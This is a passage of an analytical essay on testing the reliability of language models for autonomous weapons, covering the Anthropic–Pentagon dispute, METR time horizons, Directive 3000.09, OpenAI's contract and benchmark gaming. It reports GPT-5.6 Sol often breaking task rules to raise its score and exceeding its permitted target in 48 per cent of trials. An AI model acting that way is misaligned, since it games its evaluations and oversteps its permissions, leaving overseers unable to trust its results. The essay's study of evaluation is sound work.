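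Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also gave it five rewordings of each instruction, changed the format of the data it received and made its tools fail with a probability of 20 per cent. After each task they asked the model how confident it was. They calculated twelve measures from the results and grouped them under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

They measured consistency of outcome by averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the model's success rate on a task. A model that always succeeds on a task scores 1, and so does one that always fails. A model that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64. By design, the measure doesn't distinguish consistent success from consistent failure. A weapon that attacked every ambulance it saw would score 1, so a threshold would need to combine this measure with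 a limit on errors.

Over 24 months, the models became substantially more accurate but only slightly more reliable overall. Reliability rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on the general ones. Models often failed when repeating a task they had already completed, and larger models were frequently less consistent than small ones. Models handled broken tools well, but many did worse when instructions were reworded without changing the meaning, although the latest models did modestly better. A weapon with that weakness might carry out a commander's order in one phrasing and misinterpret it in another, so a tester would have to vary the wording of orders as well as the terrain.

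The findings on confidence matter for a weapon that is supposed to hold fire when its confidence is low. Recent models have become better calibrated, meaning that when they report 80 per cent confidence, they are right closer to 80 per cent of the time. But a model can be well calibrated on average and still be no less confident when it is wrong. The researchers therefore checked how often a model gave higher confidence to a task it had completed than to one it had failed. This measure has generally improved on the airline tasks but not on the general tasks, where it got worse in some of the newest models. If a weapon's confidence does not fall when it is about to make a mistake, a rule to hold fire below 95 per cent would prevent good shots without preventing many bad ones.

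Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of their overall score because an average can hide a system that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1 per cent. The newest models broke the airline's rules much less often than older ones, and most of their violations were minor. The study used only two sets of tasks, relied on another language model to judge violations and did not include deliberate attacks. It was also small. Five attempts at each of 26 tasks make 130 runs, and by the rule of three, even 130 independent runs without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 2.3 per cent, more than a hundred times Vehicle V's limit.

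METR's measurements lead to a similar conclusion by a different method. Its researchers time skilled people on tasks, then fit a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from how long a task takes those people. A model's 50 per cent and 80 per cent time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve predicts those chances of success. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists figures from METR's data file as of October 2026.

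| Model | Released | 50 per cent horizon | 80 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

The required success rate changes which model looks better. At a 50 per cent success rate, Claude Opus 4.6 can handle tasks almost twice as long as Gemini 3.1 Pro can, but at 80 per cent Gemini is ahead. The margins of error are wide enough that either ranking could be wrong. Still, a buyer who chose a model for a dangerous job by its 50 per cent score might choose the less reliable one.

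An 80 per cent success rate would be far too low for a weapon, but METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon. Estimating one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. As a rough illustration, extending the curves that fit the table's figures gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 99 per cent horizon of about 20 seconds and the early Mythos about three and a half minutes. At 99.9 per cent, these fall to less than half a second and about 12 seconds. Nobody has checked the curves that far out, and they describe software work, so they can't be used to predict performance in targeting. They do show how much a horizon can shrink as the required success rate rises, and how much the figures improved in two months.

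METR is also running out of hard tasks. Its collection has 228 tasks, of which only 31 take a person eight hours or more, according to Metavert. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that the latest models could do most of them. It now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A tester of weapons would face a similar difficulty, needing enough hard scenarios to make a very good model fail at all.

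In June, METR (2026) found that its 50 per cent horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how it counted runs in which the model broke a task's rules to get a better score, which the model often did. The horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. The parties to a weapons threshold could honestly reach results that far apart if they had not agreed beforehand how to score, say, a correct hit from outside the permitted area.

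This problem appears to be partly solved in a newer model. OpenAI tested whether its models would go beyond the target they had permission to work on when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the public version, did so 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0 per cent of the time. How tightly the second result limits the true rate depends on the number of trials. Zero violations in 100 trials would still be consistent with a true rate of 3 per cent, and zero in 3,000 with a rate of 0.1 per cent.

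None of these tests had a model choose a target, but a tester could adapt the methods by showing the model each scene several times, rewording the commander's order, blinding a sensor halfway through, and comparing the model's confidence when it was right with its confidence when it was wrong. This would not give a rate of wrongful attacks to compare with a limit of 2 in 10,000. It would take much less work as a first stage, however, and a model that attacked a vehicle under one wording but not under another would not need to go on to the second stage.

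### Getting by with fewer field trials

Road-testing a car takes as long as driving the miles, but a model can be tested on simulated encounters as fast as computers can run it. If one encounter cost ten cents of computing, 60,000 would cost $6,000, and the 300,000 failure-free trials needed for a failure rate limit of 1 in 100,000 would cost $30,000. For the component that chooses targets, the main obstacle is therefore the expense of building realistic scenarios and agreeing on the right answer to each, not the number of trials. Software can turn one ambulance scene into a thousand by changing the lighting and the vehicle's color, but all of them will lack whatever the designer left out of the first.

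Testing a system on reconstructions of real incidents is a partial remedy. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its own system in place of each driver. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. An army could likewise reconstruct attacks in which its soldiers killed civilians by mistake and test whether the model would have held fire. This would provide persuasive evidence about whether the model avoids human mistakes, but no evidence about mistakes that no soldier would make, such as taking tape on a roof for a rocket launcher, and those may matter most with a new kind of machine.

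Kalra and Paddock also recommended pilot schemes, with rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. Anthropic and the Department could start with a mission where civilians are rare, such as the attack on tanks in open desert, and widen the permission as the record grew. Arkin's proposal to confine robots to narrow missions would fit this approach. But the safest places for a pilot yield the least evidence about the harm people fear, because the robots encounter few civilians there.

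Some safety researchers think the count of clean trials alone is the wrong starting point. One objected in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, that Kalra and Paddock treat a car as if nothing were known about it except its mileage. Nobody would build an autonomous car without many precautions, and these give engineers some confidence before it drives at all, so the better question is how much confidence the driving adds. The researcher conceded that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on the confidence beforehand.

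For example, suppose everyone agrees that a weapon fails either once in 100,000 encounters or once in 1,000. The Department is 90 per cent sure that the lower rate is correct, and Anthropic thinks the odds are even. After 1,000 trials without a failure, correct reasoning would leave the Department 96 per cent sure and Anthropic only 73 per cent sure. Anthropic would need about 3,000 such trials to reach 95 per cent.

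Unlike aircraft software, a language model has no traceable design to justify that initial confidence, so the initial figure comes largely from how earlier models behaved and how much each side trusts whoever trained this one. The Department and Anthropic are unlikely to agree on that figure, but they could still agree on a fixed number of trials that neither would have chosen alone.

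## Who sets the bar and who measures it

Even if Anthropic and the Department of War agreed on a fixed number of trials, they would still have to decide who sets the level Claude must reach, who runs the tests, who sees the results, and who declares the restriction over. One party can hold all four roles, like a driving school that writes the driving test, examines its own pupils, keeps the marks secret and issues the licences. The school's examiners might be honest, but other road users could not check.

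### Two decisions about Claude

The Department decided whether to approve each new version of Claude for its systems, and Anthropic decided whether to keep its ban on autonomous weapons. Both decisions depended on how well Claude performed.

| Role | Approving a new Claude model | Ending the weapons ban |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the level | The Department | Anthropic, which stated none |
| Running the tests | The Department and cloud providers | Nobody |
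| Seeing the results | The Department and cloud providers, with feedback to Anthropic | Nobody, as there were no results |
| Declaring the outcome | The Department | Anthropic |

Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California took her account of the approval tests from Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, and the government's lawyers relied on the same description in their argument. The testers check each model's security and give it prompts that imitate real work, and Anthropic only responds to their feedback and requests. According to Ramasamy, government customers only praised Claude's performance, apart from the argument over restrictions.

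None of this affected the weapons ban. The Department could approve a model for analysing intelligence, but Anthropic did not have to allow any other use, however well the model scored in the Department's tests. Anthropic could lift the ban at any time, but it had never tested Claude for the use it banned.

Anthropic's offer of joint research on reliability might have connected the two decisions, because engineers from both sides would have measured the same failures. Amodei says the Department did not accept the offer. As he described it, the offer did not specify how reliable the systems had to be, and it left the final decision with Anthropic. The Department may therefore have seen little to gain from research that could confirm its supplier's reasons for refusing.

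The Department also combined roles when it assessed Anthropic. Its regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence before it can designate a supplier under section 3252. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote the assessment instead, while negotiating with the company about its restrictions. He declared that his office had taken over such assessments for AI after reorganisations in 2025. Lin held that this broke the Department's own rules. A negotiator who can declare the other side a security risk has a powerful bargaining tool, though Michael may well have been the official who knew most about AI.

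### Exceptions by telephone

In his assessment of 2 March, Michael also accused Anthropic of wanting to approve operational decisions, but he did not explain when or how it had asked to. Three weeks later, in a declaration to the court, he based the accusation on a meeting on 4 December 2025, where he says Anthropic told the Department to call in real time for any exception to a red line.

Lin described this as an offer to permit exceptions to the usage policies. Her description and Michael's could both fit the same conversation. An exception loosens a ban, so Anthropic could see the call as a concession, but a commander under attack would still need a company's permission before acting.

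If Michael's account is accurate, whoever answered the phone at Anthropic would have set the level, judged whether Claude met it and lifted the ban for one mission, all without a test. The caller might have told the company something relevant, such as that no civilians were nearby, but the company would have had no way to confirm this and no failure rates to apply it to.

Exceptions can instead be reviewed after they are used. During the Second World War, some American fighter planes had a thin wire across the last part of the throttle's travel. A pilot in danger could push through it for a few minutes of power beyond the engine's normal limit, and mechanics who found the wire broken knew they had to inspect the engine. A contract could similarly let a commander override a restriction in an emergency, provided the software logged the decision and both parties reviewed it afterwards. This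 might suit a ship facing a salvo of missiles, but it would suit an offensive strike much less well because the review would come after the deaths. The restriction would also have no practical effect on a commander who used the override every day.

### The developer as judge

A developer has seen its model fail more often than anyone else has. It knows which versions it abandoned, what it trained the model on, and which kinds of prompts the model still handles badly. A customer receives only the finished model and has to find these weaknesses for itself. If the developer thinks a use is dangerous, the customer has good reason to take that judgment seriously.

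The developer, Anthropic, knows much less than the Department about the weapon and the war. It cannot see the Department's prompts, and it would not know the weapon's sensors, the enemy's tricks or how long a crew has to decide. Without that knowledge, it is badly placed to judge whether a particular mission can tolerate a given failure, though it is well placed to suggest which failures the testers should look for.

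The developer's interests could also bias its judgment in either direction. An agreement worth up to $200 million is a reason to declare a model ready early. But a video of a drone running Claude destroying a bus could drive away Anthropic's civilian customers, which is a reason never to declare it ready. The developer might not know which of these interests was influencing it.

OpenAI judged for itself when it was ready for classified work. It says it stayed out at first because it "did not feel that our safeguards and systems were ready", and signed its agreement after working hard on them. It may have been right both times. But it announced the deal within hours of the government's ban on Anthropic, and the announcement included no measurement of readiness before or after that work. A sceptic therefore cannot tell how much the decision was due to better safeguards and how much to a better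 opportunity.

The government objects mainly to a developer having the authority to set the bar, not to the bar's accuracy. Michael wrote in his assessment that Anthropic "seeks to grant itself an operational veto" through its contract terms. Voters can remove a president, Congress can question a secretary and a court martial can try an officer, but none of them chose Anthropic's chief executive. Developers' rules also become harder to follow as the number of suppliers grows. A commander whose system combined models from five companies might have to remember five sets of rules during a battle.

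One answer is that Anthropic claimed a say only over its own product. Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the Department to another supplier, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many suppliers to choose from. This answer is weaker if only two or three companies make models good enough for the work, or if the military has built its systems around one of them.

Manufacturers also set limits on how customers use their products. An engine maker that sells to an air force states the highest safe temperature, and this isn't seen as taking command of the air force. But the air force can exceed the limit at its own risk, without the maker's permission. The comparison supports a developer's right to publish how reliable its model is and to refuse responsibility for other uses, but gives less support to a right to forbid those uses.

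Whoever holds the last of the four roles has most of the veto. If Anthropic agreed in advance that its ban would end when a tester it did not control reported a pass, it would have a say in the level, but after signing it could not change its mind in the middle of a war. The Department might reject even that, because it would have to wait for the pass, and "all lawful uses" does not allow for a wait.

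The president has since taken the Department's side. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, he ordered security agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of" an AI system their personnel depend on. Where the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy. It is unclear whether a written ban counts as preventing use, since a clause the supplier cannot technically enforce does not stop anyone. Agencies may grant exceptions for up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements", so joint testing with a developer that kept its restrictions might still be possible.

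### The military as judge

Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote Directive 3000.09, told Schneider that "nobody wants their weapons to work more than militaries". Soldiers may die if a weapon fails, so they have a strong reason to test it properly. They also know things an engineer in San Francisco doesn't, such as how a surrendering crew behaves or how an enemy disguises its trucks. A commander who misuses a weapon is accountable under military law.

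Horowitz also proposes a bar, which is that an autonomous weapon is ready once it is at least as good as existing weapons. He thinks language models don't yet meet it, and finds it hard to imagine one passing the Pentagon's own review. If he is right, the Department would have reached the same conclusion as Anthropic had it tested honestly, and the two sides were fighting over who had the right to make that judgment.

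The incentive Horowitz describes is stronger for some errors than for others. Soldiers suffer when a weapon misses an enemy tank or attacks its own side, but when it destroys a farmer's truck, the victims are foreigners with no vote or contract. A military tester could be strict about the first kind of error and unintentionally lax about the second.

The Department also badly wants autonomous weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the Department's plan to put the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Hegseth announced the command on 30 September, and a memo of 30 November requires it to be ready for initial operations by 1 October 2027. If Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, Hegseth can, according to the memo, delegate the powers available to him as necessary.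 The plan is about cheap drones in large numbers, not language models in particular. Still, a tester who found a serious fault shortly before October 2027 would be reporting it to people trying to meet that deadline.

Even a military tester with no such pressure would lack an agreed method. Horowitz says it is hard to work out how to test large language models for uses where mistakes can kill. He thinks this work has to happen alongside improvements to the models.

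### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department's procedures for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons date from 2012. A 2023 update left the core of the procedures unchanged, according to the Department's own publication, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023).

Engineers first have to check the hardware and software, then test the whole weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The tests should give the Department confidence that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended or, if it can't, will stop or ask for instructions. If anyone changes the system after its first operational tests, testers have to check that the change has not damaged its safety features. A weapon run by Claude would need this check every time it was given a new model.

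Most new kinds of autonomous weapon also need approval from three senior officials, once before development begins and again before troops receive the weapon. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. Michael holds the research post, so he would help decide whether a weapon run by Claude could enter development.

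At the first review, officials must confirm that there are plans to test the weapon's reliability to a standard that fits the consequences of an unintended attack. Aviation similarly requires worse failures to be rarer, but it has a table of probabilities, which the Department does not provide. The Department has left the required level of reliability as open as Amodei did, but it has specified much that he didn't, including what kind of conditions the tests must cover, who decides, and when a system needs testing again.

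Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, and so are supervised autonomous weapons that defend a crewed ship or base by shooting at incoming missiles. For other weapons, the deputy secretary can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) acknowledged that the update had added design constraints and review requirements, but criticised it for keeping the waivers and leaving key terms ambiguous.

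Outsiders have learned almost nothing about how the review works in practice. In 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the Department had not required any weapon to undergo the review. Either no proposed weapon had been autonomous and lethal enough to need it, or the Department had waived it for any that were. For DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), reporters again asked whether the Department had assessed any autonomous weapons, and whether refusing to comment was official policy.

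An enacted law listed in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, requires the secretary to tell Congress's defence committees within 30 days about any waiver of the review. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and state how long it will last. The committees will therefore know when the Department has skipped a review, but they won't necessarily learn how weapons performed in the reviews that took place.

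### The overdue revision

The June memorandum ordered an update to the Directive by 3 September. The Department does not appear to have published it by early December. Just Security hoped the update would tighten the Directive's definitions. Any change to those definitions could alter which weapons need senior approval.

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth about the risk that a rushed revision would pose to American troops and their allies. He asked what the Department would do to limit the danger if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or left commanders less room for human judgement. The memorandum orders faster fielding, because it calls for rapid deployment of AI and requires the new Directive to be consistent with that policy. It does not order compressed testing or less room for commanders' judgement, and it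 requires rigorous testing of AI systems in general and respect for the chain of command.

The White House also ordered the Department and the intelligence agencies to submit, within 120 days, standard methods for testing national security AI. It called for a plan that includes a test range, if Congress provides the money. The memorandum defines reliability as the ability to perform "as required, without failure, under given conditions". The definition is sensible, but it leaves open what the weapon must do and under which conditions. Under the memorandum, someone in the executive branch would always decide this.

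The Pentagon office best placed to challenge a weak test, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, has become smaller. Congress created it in 1983 because many members doubted that the armed services would judge their own weapons strictly. The Senate must confirm its director, who reports to Congress as well as to the secretary. A major weapons programme generally cannot enter full production until the director has reported on its tests. Directive 3000.09 also gives the office oversight of testing standards for autonomous weapons.

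In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support, saying that a review had found redundant and non-essential work. He may be partly right, since the services run most of the trials themselves and the office mainly checks their plans and results. But autonomous weapons need more checking than ordinary ones. If testers must stage tens of thousands of encounters for each version of a model, half as many people will have to examine much more evidence.

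### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI avoided the argument about who sets the bar by adopting the Department's bar. It published the main clause of its agreement, which allows the Department to use its models "for all lawful purposes". The models may not "independently direct autonomous weapons", but this limit applies only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause also cites Directive 3000.09 by its date, 25 January 2023, for the rule that AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must go through rigorous testing before deployment.

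The restriction is easy to check in one respect, because a lawyer can read the Department's unclassified policies and see where they require human control. But it depends on those policies, not on how well the model performs. The Department could end the restriction by changing a policy even if the model had not improved, or keep it for years after models had become excellent. As the customer, the Department holds all four roles, apart from whatever OpenAI can achieve through its own safety software.

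OpenAI denies that the Department can change the standard. It says the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so its models must stay within the current standards even if the government relaxes them. Katrina Mulligan, who leads its national security partnerships, wrote that OpenAI had intended "applicable law" to mean the law on the day of signing.

*Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) argues that the published wording does not freeze the law as it stood when the contract was signed. Courts normally take "lawful" to mean lawful at the time the contract is performed. In 1871 a railway gave a couple named Mottley free passes for life to settle their injury claims. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court held that the railway no longer had to honour theirs. Parties who want to freeze the law usually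 add a clause that says so, which suggests that contracts without one follow the law as it changes.

Howard and Versweyveld also cite *United States v. Winstar*, a 1996 case about savings banks. Federal regulators had promised favourable accounting rules to healthy banks that took over failing ones, and Congress later abolished those rules. The banks' contracts required them to comply with all applicable laws, which the Court read as including future laws. Howard and Versweyveld compare that wording to OpenAI's "consistent with applicable law".

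Their cases do not quite match the situation OpenAI fears. The railway could not obey the new law and keep its promise. If the Department relaxed Directive 3000.09, it could still follow the old version, because nothing would forbid it to be more careful than its own rules require. A customer can promise not to do something legal. The banks in *Winstar* also won their claim that the government had broken its promise and owed them damages. If the Department broke a clearly written promise to follow the 2023 Directive, it might therefore owe OpenAI damages, even if no court would order it to keep the promise.

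The hard question is whether the Department made such a promise. OpenAI's best evidence is the word "must" and the date in the clause, which would be odd to include if any later version would do. Howard and Versweyveld reply that the sentence only describes the Directive and creates no duty of its own. Their reading seems stronger, because the sentence begins with "Per", which attributes the rule to the Directive, and the restriction on autonomous weapons mentions "Department policy" without a date. Mulligan explained what OpenAI had intended, but not whether the Department shared that intention. OpenAI may have stronger clauses that it has not published, though it had good reason to publish the strongest.

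Several specialists agree with the critics. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, wrote that the only real limits are the law and the Department's own policy, which it can change "whenever it wants". Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, endorsed a similar reading, though he also commented on a draft of Howard and Versweyveld's article.

Even if OpenAI wins the argument, the frozen Directive does not require a human in the loop, and it permits fully autonomous weapons that pass its tests and reviews. It also includes the waiver for urgent military need. OpenAI would have secured the Department's 2023 procedures, which are worth having, but not its announced red line against using its technology to direct autonomous weapons.

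If Howard and Versweyveld are right, the June memorandum makes the bar much less stable. The Department will now review the Directive every year, which CSIS points out is its first fixed revision cycle. Each review could change what OpenAI's contract forbids without anyone reopening the contract.

OpenAI would have some influence over those changes. The Department told OpenAI that it planned a working group of AI developers, cloud providers and the Department's own policy and operations staff. OpenAI could also terminate the contract if the Department breached it. But if the contract simply followed the Department's policy, a developer could not call a new policy a breach, even if it considered the policy reckless.

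### A tester from outside

An independent body would have no stake in winning the contract or equipping a command. The Department could not dismiss a failing result as the supplier's ideology, and Anthropic could not dismiss a passing one as the customer's wishful thinking. The body would need security clearance, access to the model and the weapon, and enough expertise to design the tests, and both sides would have to be bound by the result.

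Government agencies already test frontier models. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which began as the AI Safety Institute, has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024 that give it access to their models before release. It tests mainly for dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine the top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

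These tests concern danger thresholds, so a team that tries to get a model to write an attack on a power grid does not learn whether the model would spare an ambulance. Outsiders may not see the results. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that in early November the administration was refusing to release information on its AI testing framework.

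Joint testing is possible even when the subject is secret. In 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear warheads, began testing Claude models in a classified setting to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Anthropic supplied the models, and the agency supplied knowledge that no company may hold. A test of targeting could divide the work the same way.

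But such cooperation can end abruptly. After the president's order of 27 February, the same agency told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders, according to Lin. She does not say whether these covered the nuclear tests. A tester that depends on the president for its budget and permissions may lose both during a dispute, when it is most useful.

Private auditors would be less exposed to that pressure. In July 2026, Illinois passed the first US state law requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028 and could create firms with the skills to examine a developer's evidence and a reputation to protect. But an auditor working under state law would have no right to enter a classified network or a Pentagon test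 range, and an audit of a developer would not measure how often a particular vehicle attacks the wrong target.

A tester can also lose its independence gradually by relying on the people it examines. The Federal Aviation Administration authorises Boeing employees to do much of its certification work, partly because they know the aircraft far better than the agency's own staff do. It used this system for the 737 MAX, and investigators later criticised how little the agency had understood about the flight-control function involved in both crashes. A small body testing Claude would need Anthropic's engineers to explain the model and the Department's officers to explain the mission. To stay independent, it would have to write the scenarios and score the answers itself.

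Congress could create such a body, but its main proposals for the 2027 defence bill have other aims. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, added a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The Senate committee's draft bill would require targeting records, which could help testers as well as investigators if Congress gave anyone outside the Department the right to see them. Neither proposal would set a level of reliability, and provisions that one committee approves are often dropped before both chambers agree on a bill.

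The Pentagon's operational testing office may be the most practical candidate to do the measuring. It already has the clearances, it can demand data from the services, and it reports to Congress. Anthropic could agree to end its ban on one kind of mission if the office's director certified that the weapon had met a threshold both parties had set beforehand. The Department could hardly call that a vendor's veto, since one of its own officials would decide. Anthropic would be taking a larger risk, because the secretary who wants the weapon also controls the size of the office. It could reduce that risk by asking for a minimum number of trials, access to the failures for its own engineers, and test scenarios written by a laboratory outside the Department.

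## How the measurement can be gamed

Even an honest and independent tester can reach the wrong answer. Other people usually supply the model, help design the scenarios and argue over the scoring rules, and most of them want a particular result. They can skew the test without lying, since someone who hopes for a pass may stop looking for problems too early.

### Who gains from a wrong result

A developer must add safeguards when its model scores above a danger threshold, so it gains by understating what the model can do. When a score above a lifting threshold would end a ban on a use, anyone who wants that use gains by overstating the model's capability. A developer that would rather keep the ban can accept the score and raise the threshold.

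| Party | Interest | Likely distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Developer near a danger threshold | Releasing the model without costly safeguards | Understates capability, or calls a high score inconclusive |
| Customer that wants the use | Permission to deploy | Overstates capability through easy scenarios or lenient scoring |
| Developer that wants the contract | An end to its own ban | Overstates capability, or reports only its best version |
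| Developer that wants to keep the ban | A reason to go on refusing | Raises the bar or adds conditions after seeing the score |
| Tester that wants repeat business | The next commission | Favours whoever pays |

Outsiders can sometimes use these conflicting interests to challenge a company's claims about its model. A company that advertises its model's skill at reading satellite images will struggle to persuade the Department of War that the model can't distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones.

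Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, in a test of running influence campaigns, a version of the model without safeguards scored within the range associated with the company's threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to separate strong models and because the people being manipulated were simulated. Both reasons are sensible, but if Claude passed an equally easy targeting test with simulated civilians, the Department would have the same reasons to distrust the result and much less incentive to disclose them.

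Raising a threshold can be legitimate. Developers ought to revise their thresholds as they learn more about a danger, and in its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. To judge whether a revision corrects the threshold or evades it, an outsider needs the old wording and the scores that went with it. The Department can similarly evade a restriction by redefining "autonomous" so that the restriction no longer covers its weapon.

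### Easy measures and friendly test ranges

In February 1991, President George H. W. Bush told workers at the Patriot's manufacturer that the missile had intercepted 41 of the 42 Iraqi Scuds it had engaged. An Army general later explained to Congress that "intercepted" meant only that a Patriot and a Scud had crossed paths. In 1992, Congress's auditors found strong evidence that the Patriot had destroyed the warhead in about 9 per cent of engagements. The evidence for the rest was too weak to tell either way. The count of 41 may have been accurate, but it did not measure how many warheads were destroyed, which was what mattered to people on the ground.

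A machine also looks better when it is compared with a weak baseline. For years Tesla published the crash rate of cars using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, beside an average for all American driving. But people use Autopilot mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile whoever is driving, and Teslas are newer than the average car. Waymo's researchers avoided this problem by matching their human baseline to the places where its taxis drive. Someone testing a weapon could get the same advantage by comparing it with exhausted conscripts or by giving the soldiers blurred images.

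The choice of test conditions can make the task easier. In July 2001 an American interceptor destroyed a dummy warhead above the Pacific. The dummy carried a beacon that transmitted its position, and the Pentagon used the signal to steer the interceptor until the interceptor's own sensors took over. Officials said the beacon stood in for a radar they had not yet built. That was a reasonable way to develop the system, but an enemy warhead would not carry a beacon, so the hit was weak evidence that the system would work in war.

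The adapter, the software that connects a model to a test, can affect the score as much as the scenario does. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well models cope with unfamiliar environments, and 99 per cent with a new adapter. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported both figures. OpenAI put the higher one, as 99.9 per cent, near the top of its announcement. Neither figure is false, but if the pass mark were 90 per cent, whoever chose the adapter would decide whether the model passed.

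Testers of Claude Fable 5 had to decide what counted as the model, because its safeguards could stop it from answering and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, could then take over. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, this happened on roughly 8 per cent of the tasks in one independent index. Some testers tried to measure Fable alone, while others included the refusals and substitutions a customer would encounter. A weapons developer could honestly defend either method and would probably choose the one that gave the better score.

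### Training towards the test

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. For about a year and a half, developers used it to show how well their models could fix bugs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gives two reasons why the company abandoned it. First, experienced engineers examined 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models did not solve consistently and found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. Second, models had seen some of the problems and answers in training. For some tasks, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the exact human-written fix or details of the problem word for word.

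The two faults together reward memory over skill. About 82 problems are faulty. If they are unsolvable without inside knowledge, a model that had never seen the answers could score at most about 84 per cent on the whole set. The best models had already reached 80.9 per cent. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the hidden tests required a setting that the problem never mentioned, and the model's reasoning referred from memory to the software release that had introduced that setting.

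OpenAI does not accuse anyone of doing this deliberately. The benchmark problems were public, and many developers train their models on public code. Epoch AI, a research group that does not sell a coding model, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

Training a model on data similar to a test's can raise its score without raising its general ability. Chatbot Arena is a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a model on different mixtures of data. When the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate on a test that closely tracks the Arena rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Its performance on other tasks improved little.

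A targeting model's test score could also rise without the model becoming more capable. If a contractor trained it on footage from the official test range, it might learn to identify the range's dummy ambulances by the scratched door they all shared. It would then spare every ambulance in the test, despite having learned almost nothing about ambulances in general.

### Twenty attempts and one pass

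A developer can also choose which results to publish, without changing its models. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and another 16 on an image leaderboard. The site also did not guarantee that the version it ranked was the one the public could use.

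To measure how much private testing could help a company, the researchers entered two identical copies of one of their own models. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. The difference was within the margin of error, but a company that published only the higher score would have gained four places without improving the model. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

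The paper also simulates the gain from testing more versions, but its estimates are inconsistent (about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 for twenty in another), so the live experiment is better evidence. Most of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with Meta and had its own models on the Arena. That gave them a motive to complain, but it doesn't explain why two copies of one model got different scores.

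If a model is permitted once it reaches a pass mark, testing enough inadequate models makes it likely that one will be permitted by luck. Suppose 20 models are all inadequate and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64 per cent. A customer who heard only about that pass would take it as strong evidence that the model was adequate, because a single inadequate model would pass only one time in 20.

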